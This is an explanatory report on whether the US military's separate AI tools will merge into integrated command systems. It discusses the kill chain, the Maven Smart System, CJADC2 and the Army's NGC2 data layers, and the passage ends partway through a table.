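# Will separate military AI tools merge into integrated command systems?

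## Command and control, military AI tools and what integration means

Armed forces use many separate AI programs, and most of them do one narrow job. One program picks out vehicles in satellite images, another translates intercepted radio traffic, and others predict when an engine will need repair or work out which aircraft could reach a target soonest. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone has 55 AI models at various stages of deployment, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defense think tank. Several militaries now want to join these tools into one command system, in which the output of one program feeds the next and commanders work from common data. It is unclear whether they will succeed or what the joined system would look like.

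Whether these tools merge matters for human oversight because people now move information between them. An analyst who carries a detection from one program to another by hand is slow, but has a chance to notice that the supposed missile launcher is a water tanker. Once the programs connect directly, that chance disappears unless someone designs a check to replace it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes this worry central to *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's joint report with the monitoring group Airwars. She describes a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another.

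Merging the tools would also give whoever builds or runs the common system a say over which data commanders see and which other tools they can add. Officials from several US defense organizations told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that they feared becoming locked in to certain vendors (*Defense Command and Control*, 2025).

### Command and control, and battle management

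Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that make it possible. Battle management is the part of command and control that directs activities during an operation. A general exercises command and control in the broad sense by ranking enemy missile launchers above supply trucks as targets and naming the officers who may approve strikes. An officer in an operations center who sends a particular drone after a particular launcher is doing battle management.

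Most AI tools in this field are decision-support systems, which analyze data and suggest options to a human who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees, and describes a later shift from hand-written rules to training on data. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes that they could help with nearly any recurring decision that draws on large volumes of mixed data, not only targeting. Targeting has the clearest sequence of steps, so it is the easiest place to see what each tool does.

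### The kill chain, step by step

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists the same six in *What is the kill chain*. American planners normally schedule attacks on fixed targets, such as bridges, three or four days ahead. The six steps apply to unplanned targets, such as a truck carrying a missile launcher that has just driven out of a warehouse.

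To find the launcher truck, commanders need a sensor already looking in roughly the right place, and in this case a satellite happens to photograph the road. A computer-vision model, trained on labeled pictures, draws a box around the truck and marks it as a possible launcher. The result is only a candidate for further investigation. The argument for automating this step is the volume of imagery. Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The 2022 figure appears in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

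In the fix step, staff establish what the object is and exactly where it is. Under American doctrine, they ask whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, what its crew intends. They may turn more sensors towards the truck, which can mean pulling a drone off its planned job. Data fusion helps with this step. Palantir, a US data-software company, sells MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar, acoustic and other feeds. The firm Primer sells a narrower tool that scans intercepted Russian speech for place names and weapons and summarizes it in English. Both descriptions rest largely on the companies' marketing. Wood and colleagues also point out that such tools fail in different ways. For example, a speech model may flag a harmless local expression, an error that doesn't arise with satellite images.

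The launcher now drives off. Tracking software links detections across time and sensors so that a moving object keeps a single identity. If the launcher enters a tunnel and three similar trucks come out, staff may have to repeat the fix step, and possibly the find step. Analysts can also use recorded data to trace the launcher back to where it came from, such as a warehouse, which may turn out to be the better target.

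The target step can take the longest. Staff in the operations center check the launcher against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (directives on when and how forces may fight). They estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. For the most urgent targets, approval authority can pass from the joint force commander to the air commander and on to the chief of an operations-center division. Certain sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander.

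Several narrow tools are used in this one step. Planning aids generate and compare courses of action. Matching software pairs the launcher with the aircraft or batteries that could hit it. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute, describes optimization algorithms that refine both the pairing and the timing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a Palantir application in use at the US Air Force can search unstructured material for signs of civilians nearby. Much of that information is in PDFs, videos and social media posts, which staff cannot review by hand fast enough for a targeting cycle.

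To engage, staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the operator of the chosen weapon. Any AI at this point is usually inside the weapon. For example, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator in an emergency. Its algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is just over nine hours of footage at 24 frames per second, and they doubt that it is enough.

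Assessment is the last step in the chain. Sensors observe the target after the attack, and staff compare the result with the effect they wanted. The Modern War Institute suggests using clustering models, which group similar data, and tools that help people interpret images for this step. If the launcher survived, staff may recommend another attack.

Sari (2026) draws on military doctrine to describe target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages, with no single moment of choice. Software can therefore shape the outcome well before anyone considers firing, by affecting which candidates remain after each stage. American forces have used AI at several of these stages in combat. The Decoder, relaying March 2026 reporting by the Wall Street Journal, listed the uses of AI in the war with Iran as intelligence gathering, target selection, mission planning and damage assessment.

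### The swivel chair

Every tool in the chain can work well while the chain runs slowly. GAO's auditors describe the reason with a Pentagon phrase, "swivel chair" analysis. Data reach an operations center from several systems and on several displays, so analysts read one screen, turn to another, and enter what they found by hand into yet another system. In the launcher's case, the image analyst's coordinates, the radar track and the list of available aircraft might sit in three programs, and someone would have to update the other two each time the truck moves.

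The problem affects planning as well as targeting. Planners at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used to collect information from operational planners, then from logistics planners, and combine it in documents and slide decks to judge whether a plan was feasible.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 effort to bring AI to its forces, said that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that going from identifying a target to acting on it used to require eight or nine systems. Both men have an interest in the software they credit with fixing these problems, and CSIS, which quotes them, cites no measurement behind either figure, so both are best read as impressions. GAO, which has no such stake, also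 found that US operations centers largely relied on staff to move information between separate systems by hand.

Poor software is only part of the reason military tools are hard to integrate. Data also arrive in different formats and at different levels of classification, often on separate networks, and a better interface does not change the rules on sharing them. Some records, for example, carry a marking that bars release to any foreign national, and that marking may be difficult to change when someone wants to share the record with an ally, even if it was too strict to begin with.

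### Five levels of integration

People use "integration" to mean anything from a shared file format to a machine that fires weapons. Integration can be divided into five levels, according to how much information passes between programs without a person transferring it.

**Shared data** means that programs can read one another's records. This usually requires a data layer and application programming interfaces (APIs). A data layer is shared software between the data sources and the applications, and APIs define how one program requests data or actions from another. Companies sometimes keep their APIs proprietary, and GAO found that this can restrict the government's ability to connect applications.

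**A shared picture** means that everyone sees the same objects in the same places on one display. The best-known example is Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir built and US commands use to fuse data, manage targets and plan operations. It now has more than 100,000 users, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). At Central Command, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

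**Linked workflows** let the result of one task start the next, so staff can move from a detection to a strike request without changing programs or retyping anything.

**Joint recommendations** combine the outputs of several tools into proposed actions. In public demonstrations, MSS lets a user compare strike options by time, distance and fuel, and a recommendation algorithm can rank the options before the user chooses one.

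**Automated action** means that software carries out a step without waiting for a person to approve it.

The same launcher looks quite different at each level.

| Level | What happens with the launcher |
|---|---|
| Shared data | The image-recognition program stores the truck's position where the radar and strike teams' programs can read it. Each team still has to look it up on its own screen. |
| Shared picture | The truck appears as one symbol on a map that intelligence officers, operators and lawyers all see, and the symbol moves as the truck does. |
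| Linked workflows | An officer clicks on the symbol and opens a strike request with the position and images already in it. The no-strike check starts from the same record. The officer picks the weapon. |
| Joint recommendations | Software puts a nearby jet first and a rocket battery second, because the battery is faster but there are houses close to the road. The officer accepts, changes or rejects the ranking. |
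| Automated action | Software diverts a drone to keep the truck in view without asking anyone. At the extreme, it also picks the weapon and sends the order to fire when conditions that commanders set earlier are met. |

A force can be at different levels for different tasks. It might automate the tracking of a launcher, use joint recommendations to choose the weapon, and still assess the damage by swivel chair. Automated action also doesn't require an integrated command system. Weapons that select and engage targets without human input at the time have existed for decades, as Wood and colleagues note, and most of them do so inside a single missile or gun system. Automation across many tools would be a larger change, since an error at the find step could carry through to the engage step. Pace adds to the difficulty well before that point. RUSI analysts warn that when people and machines work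 at different speeds, the technology may come to drive the decisions it was meant to support, even under tight safeguards.

### Interoperability and consolidation

The five levels measure how deeply tools connect, but not whether they stay separate. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange and use data. Consolidation goes further, either replacing the separate tools with a common system or moving them inside one.

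American doctrine already describes the interoperable kind of integration. Scattered command posts exchange target information over common data links such as Link 16, a military radio network, well enough to act as a single command-and-control system, though each post keeps its own equipment. Using the data is harder than exchanging it. If one program files a mobile launcher under "truck" and another has a separate category for mobile launchers, the second program can receive the first's message without identifying the vehicle as a launcher. Each program has an ontology, the set of categories and relations it uses to represent the world, and separate systems need some way to translate between ontologies. A single platform avoids much of that work because it imposes one ontology on all its users.

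Stanley said in September 2026 that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that US personnel used to analyze data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). His office, which runs MSS, was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until that autumn and is now the Super Intelligence Office (SIO).

Some arrangements fall between interoperability and integration. Palantir has shown MSS taking in detections from another company's AI system. The outside tool still runs on its own, so this counts as interoperability, but every user works in Palantir's interface. A practical test is how easily the customer can drop a supplier. If the tools are only interoperable, the Pentagon can replace the image-recognition program and keep the rest, though dropping the platform would be a far bigger job.

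### CJADC2 and the three forecasts

The Pentagon calls this goal Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a concept for linking sensors, forces and commanders across the services and with allies. It dates from 2019, when the slogan was "every sensor to every shooter", and the word "combined", which refers to allies, was added in 2023. The Pentagon can buy systems that contribute to CJADC2, but there is no single CJADC2 system. A requirements document of October 2024 defines the concept most specifically, setting out 12 functions in four groups. The functions for situational awareness are to process data between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, compare the people available with those needed, and track targets continuously. The planning functions are to bring together the actions of the different services, generate and select courses of action, and fit plans to those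 of higher headquarters. The functions for directing forces are to manage authorities such as the rules of engagement, pass orders down so that subordinates can carry them out in their own way, and monitor the results. The functions for working with allies are to share data, include allied forces in the options, and inform and direct allied commands. In terms of the five levels, the list runs from shared data to joint recommendations, and no function on it explicitly calls for weapons to fire without human approval.

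The requirements leave open whether one system or many should perform these functions, and forecasts divide on that point.

- **One platform absorbs the rest.** A single product, most likely MSS in the United States, takes over the work of other tools until staff do nearly everything inside it. The Pentagon is already extending MSS from targeting into logistics, force readiness and budget data, Defense One reported.
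- **Common standards join many tools.** Products from different companies survive and work together through published interfaces and a shared data layer, so that a commander can replace one without rebuilding the others. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control program (NGC2), for a new battlefield network, data layer and set of applications, is an attempt in this direction.
- **Fragmentation lasts.** Services, commands and allies go on buying their own systems, and staff go on carrying data between them. GAO warned in 2025 that without clear direction the Pentagon's various organizations would keep pursuing their projects "largely in isolation", and in July 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open.

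## The case that one platform will absorb the rest

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has made the boldest public case that one platform will take over from the others. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026) described MSS as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from an operator in the field to the president. He treated it as settled that the system works, and wrote that the remaining question was how to bring it to more than three million users, roughly the department's entire military and civilian workforce.

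Pentagon budget officials used the same image. In their fiscal 2027 documents, they planned to consolidate "software-centric C2 onto a single pane of glass" within the year (C2 is command and control), according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). They described the existing arrangement as "fragmented deployments". In an interview in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, says people will look back on the Iran war as the first large-scale combat operation that AI really drove, and he gives platforms such as MSS much of the credit.

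All of these people have a stake in the product, but their argument has some solid support, because MSS grew out of a narrow tool of the kind it now replaces.

### From image recognition to a command platform

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, according to heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*. Intelligence analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. The team trained computer-vision models to detect vehicles and people and alert analysts. Google supplied technology at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it soon after.

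Stanley, who led Project Maven for part of the early 2020s, now describes its founding idea, that AI would prove useful once troops had it, as a failed hypothesis. In the account he gave at a Palantir conference, which Pirate Wires reported, the models did detect cars and people, but staff ran their operations on whiteboards, slides, paper, chat and email, and had nowhere to put the detections. "The real issue is workflow," he concluded. The Maven team then sent engineers to sit with military units, study how they made decisions and build software around that. Stanley's account supports the case for Palantir's product, and he gave it at the company's own conference, but it agrees with GAO's findings on the swivel chair.

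If workflow is the bottleneck, a better detection model adds little unless its output appears in the software staff already use. A company with an excellent narrow tool would then have a strong reason to connect it to the platform, and would be in a weak position if it didn't.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided Project Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, took the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System (MSS) licenses and ran the text-based functions. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that lawmakers were holding up the handover. In 2024 the CDAO moved MSS from prototype to production. Licenses then numbered in the hundreds, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart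 System*. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the new contract would extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or in a field such as transport. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to put MSS under the CDAO and make it a program of record, an approved program with its own budget line.

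"Maven" therefore refers to a program that includes both the computer-vision models and MSS, the software through which most people use the models' output.

### How Maven Smart System works

MSS starts by taking in data feeds. Industry sources told CSIS that the number at Central Command has risen considerably from 179 in 2024. Pentagon officials now write of "thousands of discrete data streams", but they may be counting units smaller than a feed, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure growth. The feeds include drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports. Officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Before MSS, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places.

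MSS then puts a yellow box around each candidate that the computer-vision models find, and users can confirm or reject the label without leaving the program. Everything appears on one map with friendly forces and the system's data on civilians, and users can switch layers on and off.

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes Stanley's March 2026 public demonstration of the next part. A user clicks an object on the map, which turns it into a formal detection and moves it into a workflow. The software then generates possible courses of action and shows which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike. The user compares these options, with or without the software's ranking, and orders the strike from the same screen.

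What happens to that order depends on the weapon. Rozouvan's *Special Report* for the defense publisher Janes gives an example that a Palantir representative described in May 2026. The software sends a Link 16 message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. The aircraft's computer remains a separate system in this example, and MSS reaches the weapon by sending it a message in a format it already accepts, which is ordinary interoperability.

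After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensor feeds, so the last step of the kill chain happens in the same program as the first.

Palantir later added tools based on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. The tools run through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished company documentation that describes several of the tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and work through them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organization's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build and test new functions. Another feature helps staff with requests to release intelligence to allies, a notoriously slow process, and includes a policy library that a language model can search.

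Language models also change what staff can do with older AI tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from vision models and find patterns in them over time. An analyst could then ask in plain English how vehicles have moved around a depot over the past month. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without a measurement to support them, so they are best treated as one insider's estimate.

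MSS first used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, it ordered vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work but kept MSS. Officials admitted that changing models inside classified systems takes a lot of work, but they never suggested replacing the platform. That fits the forecast that only the platform's parts will become replaceable.

### What the platform has taken over so far

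The public user figures come from several officials and don't quite line up.

| Date | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Hundreds of licenses | Defense Daily |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 users | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, in Harper |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 users | Stanley |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 users | Mazol, in Harper |

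Palantir says the user base doubled every six months for more than two years, which fits the rise from 20,000 to 50,000 in eight months. The next doubling took up to eight months, so growth may have slowed slightly. In May, Stanley put the number of users at "over 50 thousand", but CSIS used Palantir's growth rate to estimate roughly 80,000 at about that time. Either Stanley was using an old number or much of the year's growth came over the summer. He also told Congress of a fourfold increase in users, but he didn't say when the count began, so it adds little to the other figures.

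Mazol attributes the most recent jump to the war with Iran. Growth may slow in peacetime, but people who learned a system during a war are unlikely to give it up.

The spread of MSS across the organization is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all the combatant commands were using it by March 2026. The Marine Corps says it bought its first license within five months of a request from its field forces. A Marine headquarters used the software in the 2025 Balikatan exercise. The first license covered certain units on one secret network. Since October 1, 2026, commands at every level of the service, including the reserves, have been able to give their people accounts on any network those people are cleared for. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) cites a person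 familiar with the work who said this includes unclassified, secret and top-secret versions.

Licenses show that people may use a system. For evidence of absorption, the better cases are those in which an older way of working has ended, and there are a few:

- The Marine Corps replaced its manual process for situation reports, the regular updates that units send to their headquarters. Marines must now file them in an application that runs inside MSS, DefenseScoop reported.
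- The US Army says MSS will automate tasks that soldiers used to carry out on older systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment, the Army's existing headquarters software. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes an eight-hour course for operators and plans to teach MSS to majors at the Army's staff college.
- US European Command has built a version of MSS with the CDAO that is meant to replace its older common operational picture, the shared display of where forces are. Stanley calls it the "gold standard" for work across directorates.

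A specific process has ended in the Marine Corps. The Army and European Command sources only state aims, and neither says that anyone has switched off the older system.

MSS is spreading into logistics and budget data for a practical reason. At the conference that Defense One covered, Stanley said the Iran war had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. That requires a single view of stocks, production and intended strikes, which separate logistics and targeting programs can't easily provide. He called the wider effort "horizontal integration" of the data held by different directorates, and he wants it to include modeling and simulation. Allies are also buying the software, most recently Poland (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). But nearly all the detailed evidence of absorption is American,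 and smaller forces with fewer old systems to replace may have a quite different experience.

### Why a platform might keep growing

Past growth alone does not support the forecast that one platform will absorb the rest. Growth would have to continue until little remains outside the platform, and the reason to expect this is that each addition makes the next one more attractive.

Part of the case is that programs need fewer connections when they share data through a common hub. If engineers link ten programs directly to one another, they have to build and maintain 45 connections, but linking each program to a hub takes only ten. Adding an eleventh program takes ten more connections without the hub and one with it. This advantage grows with every program, so whoever already owns the hub can add a new tool with less work than anyone else.

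The second part of the case is that the platform becomes more useful as it gains data and users. When a command connects a new source, such as commercial satellite data, every user with the right clearance can draw on it at little extra cost, so each new source is worth more as the number of users grows. Stanley testified that the MSS teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, so adding some kinds of source has evidently become quick. Users also supply data. When a Marine files a situation report inside MSS, a planner elsewhere may be able to search it, which gives the planner another reason to use the system.

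Outside developers add a third kind of growth. The budget documents include money for a software pipeline that lets other companies build and deploy applications for MSS, and money to pay those companies to fill gaps in CJADC2. Palantir demonstrated MSS taking in another company's detections and a language-model assistant answering questions about them. The Army is preparing a course for staff who want to build their own tools with little or no code. Anyone who builds for MSS gains access to its users, and each new application gives more people a reason to open an account.

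Training then makes the habit last, because an officer who learned MSS at staff college will expect to find it at the next posting. Emelia Probasco, who studies military AI at Georgetown's CSET, gave DefenseScoop a simpler explanation for the growth so far, which is that people like the software. Her explanation deserves weight because the Pentagon has a long record of buying systems that its own staff avoid.

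The benefit of adding sources to a platform has limits. A new source is worth much more to some users than to others. An officer planning fuel deliveries in Alaska, for example, gains little from a drone feed over the Persian Gulf. Platforms tend to connect the most useful sources early, so later ones may add less. Classification rules also reduce the benefit, because a source that only a few hundred people may see doesn't help the other hundred thousand users.

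More importantly, a hub reduces the connections from 45 to ten regardless of who owns it or what else it does. A data layer with published interfaces would work just as well, and any vendor's map or planning tool could then read from it. The argument is therefore strong against a future in which every tool stays separate, but much weaker against one with common standards. To predict one platform rather than shared standards, a forecaster has to show that the display, the workflows and the data belong in the same product. The best reason to think so is Stanley's lesson from the early years of Maven, when good models failed because nobody had designed the work around them.

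### Where the evidence is thin

The number of users is a poor measure of how much they use the software. An analyst who works in MSS for ten hours a day and an officer who opened an account for a training course may each count as one user. The Marine Corps has released one of the few figures for actual use, reporting that about 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before an August 2026 summit, equal to around 3 percent of its roughly 170,000 active-duty members. Only certain units had licenses at the time, so the share should rise, and the monthly figure from 2027 will be more informative than the number of accounts.

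"Replaced" is equally vague. Stanley's "six, eight, ten" systems is a loose range, and Defense One's report names none of them. If an analyst no longer has to open a program because its data now appear in MSS, the program may still be running, with its own budget and maintainers. A "single pane of glass" could mean just this, since one display can show data from dozens of separate systems. The budget officials' goal would then require only a shared picture and some linked workflows, not a merger of the tools themselves.

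In his own testimony, Stanley describes other large systems alongside MSS. The War Data Platform, which his office also runs, is supposed to be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence data. GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users in May 2026, over ten times the number that MSS reached in September. The fiscal 2027 request would also fund the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform, which CSIS describes as complementary to MSS. It also includes a browser-based virtual command center to supplement MSS, which is cloud software, for troops at the front with poor connections. An advocate of the forecast can reply that MSS will eventually absorb these products, but for now they are separate.

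Not all the commands describe MSS as the one place where they work. A Transportation Command spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it was one of several tools the command uses. This official statement may be cautious, but Transportation Command was among the first five commands under the 2024 contract, so it has had longer than most to switch.

Logistics is the weakest area by Stanley's own account. At the September conference that Harper reported on, he said the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not at "understanding the entire data architecture". By that he meant connecting supply and logistics data all the way back to procurement, and even to suppliers before the government owns the goods. MSS is spreading into logistics, but that is not yet evidence that it has absorbed logistics tools.

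A former senior defense official raised a deeper doubt in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), saying that a platform that gives commanders a common picture and a platform through which they exercise command are "two fundamentally different things". Staff can adopt a shared picture without giving up anything, since their old systems can keep running behind it. Moving command functions such as targeting onto the platform is a much bigger step, because authority, legal responsibility and the link to the weapon move with them. Stanley's demonstration shows that MSS can handle the whole sequence, but not how often commands use it that way. An unnamed former defense official, quoted in a separate DefenseScoop report, called the video an "extended Palantir commercial".

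Outsiders can't easily find out how widely the combatant commands use the Maven Smart System. In August 2026 several insiders told reporters that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress from fragmented deployments to use at scale in the commands, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. A Pentagon official wouldn't say whether every command had access to the latest version. By late November spokespersons would no longer confirm who was running the program, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. This silence isn't evidence of failure, since a military at war has reasons to keep quiet about its command software. But it means the strongest claims come from officials who are also the product's main advocates.

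Probasco sees a risk in Maven's success. She thinks it grew so fast because it had "very little structure", and doubts it would have done so if it had become a program of record earlier. The forecast extrapolates from that growth to a period when Maven will have formal requirements, testing rules and a large bureaucracy around it.

### What supporters predict, and by when

The only firm date comes from the budget documents, which put the single pane of glass in fiscal 2027, ending September 30, 2027. Stanley gave no date for reaching three million users, which would require the user base to double almost five times from 100,000. At Palantir's rate of one doubling every six months, MSS would get there in early 2029. At the slower pace of 2026, it would take until about the end of 2029. Extrapolations like these are usually too optimistic, because the keenest users sign up first and many of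 the three million have jobs that don't involve command software. Missing the target would therefore do little to weaken the forecast, which concerns people who plan and direct operations.

A better test is whether the Pentagon shuts down older systems. If one platform is absorbing the rest, then by late 2027 officials should be able to name systems that commands have retired because MSS does their work, including European Command's previous operational picture. Monthly use should be rising along with the number of accounts, and logistics planners should be working in MSS every day, as targeting staff already do.

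The forecast would be in doubt if the older systems were still running in September 2027 and MSS only gave analysts a better display of their data. It would be in more doubt if a military service chose another company's product as the data layer for its own forces and connected MSS to it from outside. If vendors could move the applications they had built on MSS to a rival platform with little rework, the Pentagon would have a popular display connected to interoperable tools, which is much closer to the forecast of common standards.

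## The case for many tools joined by common standards

The Pentagon's AI office called CJADC2 "a series of interconnected capabilities", as CSIS notes, and the officials who drafted the concept did not set out to buy one platform. According to GAO, the Pentagon team in charge of CJADC2 repeatedly told audiences from 2020 to 2024 that it was not a program of record, had no single end state, and did not center on a "singular box, platform, or system". People who take this view expect companies to go on competing while their products share data through agreed interfaces.

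These statements record an intention, and a department that plans to connect many systems can still end up with one that does most of the work. One stronger argument for separate tools is that they age at different speeds and have to work in very different places. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army. Storage and computing power hardly limit AI at the strategic level, he said, but "Down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." A planning tool that suits a headquarters with a fast cloud link may be useless to a company in a forest with radios that barely work. The Army also wants to bring in new AI models quickly, which is easier if each model is a replaceable part.

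Supporters of common standards accept that programs should connect through a hub, but they want the hub limited to shared data and published interfaces. Vendors would compete to supply the maps, planning aids and AI models that run on top of it.

### How separate programs come to share data

Suppose one company's planning tool needs the place where another company's radar program last detected the launcher truck. The radar company can publish an API that lists the requests its program accepts and the format of each response. The planning tool can then request every vehicle detected within 20 kilometers of a certain bridge in the last ten minutes and receive a list of records, each with an identification number, position, time and type. The planning company's engineers don't need to see the radar company's code, but they do need its documentation. Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data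 officer, said at a 2024 conference that data are visible and accessible to a developer when the APIs come with good documentation (Federal News Network, 2024).

A data layer serves many programs, unlike an API, which joins two. Programs publish records to it, applications read from it, and it checks who has permission to see what. In a federated arrangement, records can stay in the systems that produced them, while the layer keeps a catalog of what exists and passes each request to the right system. This suits organizations that refuse to hand over their databases, though a request fails if the link to the original system is down.

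The programs also need a shared ontology so that they interpret the records in the same way. It might specify that a launcher is a kind of vehicle, belongs to a unit, and has a position at a given time. The relations matter as much as the categories because they let a planner search for every launcher that belongs to the unit that fired yesterday, which the planner could not do with only a list of positions.

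Finally, engineers have to translate each source into the shared form because, as CSIS points out, manufacturers built many sensors around custom data formats. Much of this work is dull, such as converting between degrees and military grid references or between local and Greenwich time. Matching categories is harder. If one program files a launcher under "truck", the translator has to record a vehicle of unknown type, since a guess would put false information into the shared picture.

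### The arithmetic of 179 sources

Directly linking every pair of Central Command's 179 data sources would take 15,931 connections (179 × 178 ÷ 2). With one shared data model, each source needs a single translator, for a total of 179.

If one engineer takes ten working days to build and test each connection, and a year has 250 working days, the direct links would take about 637 years of that engineer's time and the shared model about seven.

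The larger number exaggerates the benefit, because most sources don't need to exchange data with each other. A drone camera, for example, does not need fuel inventory data. The necessary links are between sources and the applications that use them. A command with 179 sources and 40 applications would need 7,160 links if every application used every source, and 219 if sources and applications all connected to a shared model. If each application used only ten sources, there would be 400 direct links. With five sources each, there would be 200, and a shared model would no longer reduce the number of links. A shared model is therefore most useful in a large headquarters whose applications draw on many sources, and may not be worth the effort for a small unit with few tools.

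Central Command already uses MSS as its hub, so supporters of common standards still have to show that separate tools connected through published interfaces can do the same job.

### What a shared model costs

The first difficulty with common standards is getting everyone to agree on them. The military and the intelligence agencies have different data standards, GAO found, and the Pentagon has little influence over the standards that allies choose. Since November 2022, the CJADC2 team has issued a reference design that explains to developers how to model data so that other systems can use it. But GAO notes that the design contains classified elements, so a small company without clearances cannot read all of it. A standard works best when anyone who might build to it can see it. The Army partly did this in December 2025, when it shared its draft data architecture for NGC2 with industry through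 the government's contracting website and asked for comments, Heininger reports. Whoever decides the data categories also gains real influence over what commanders see.

Translators need maintenance even after everyone has agreed on a shared model. If each of 179 sources changed its format once a year, engineers would have to repair a translator more than three times a week. That is still much less work than maintaining direct links, where one change could break 178 connections. Changing the shared model itself is harder. Adding a category for decoys, for instance, could mean revising every translator whose source might report one and every application that treats all launchers as real. Such changes are therefore slow, and staff who need a new category quickly will be tempted to enter it in a free-text field, where other programs can't use it.

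Translation also loses detail. Suppose an image-recognition program reports a possible launcher with 62 percent confidence, and the shared model has a field for vehicle type but none for confidence. The translator records "launcher", and an officer who sees it on a map cannot tell how uncertain the software was. Engineers could add a confidence field, but companies calculate these scores differently, so 62 percent may not mean the same thing in two programs. A single platform has the same problem whenever it takes in outside data, and has an advantage only for tools that its own company built around one data model from the start.

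Language models could cut some of these costs. A model can read the documentation of two systems, propose which fields match and write the translator in minutes. But it may wrongly match "heading" in one system, the direction an aircraft points, with "course" in another, the direction it travels, which differ in a crosswind. Someone who knows both systems still has to check the result. Published measurements of the savings in military networks are hard to find, and the Army evidently doesn't regard translation as solved. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that after a test of NGC2 in early 2026, evaluators saw progress in AI applications but left streamlining data translation for later tests.

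The case for a shared model would mostly hold even if language models cut the work on each connection from ten days to one. Linking all of Central Command's sources directly would still take one engineer 64 years, compared with about nine months using a shared model. Easier translation would have more effect on the choice of supplier, because a customer could move its data out of one company's platform with less work. It could also prolong fragmentation, since commands could keep their old systems and patch them together when they had to.

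### NGC2 and its four layers

The Army's NGC2 is the best test of the forecast so far because its designers divided it into layers so the Army could change one without rebuilding the others.

| Layer | What it does | What the Army requires |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives soldiers their maps and command tools | Tools that run on any computing hardware and come from one central repository |
| Data | Gives all applications a common source of data, and runs AI services | Services that monitor performance, manage access and find faults |
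| Infrastructure | Stores data and runs software, with or without a cloud connection | Modular hardware in several sizes for vehicles, soldiers on foot and command posts |
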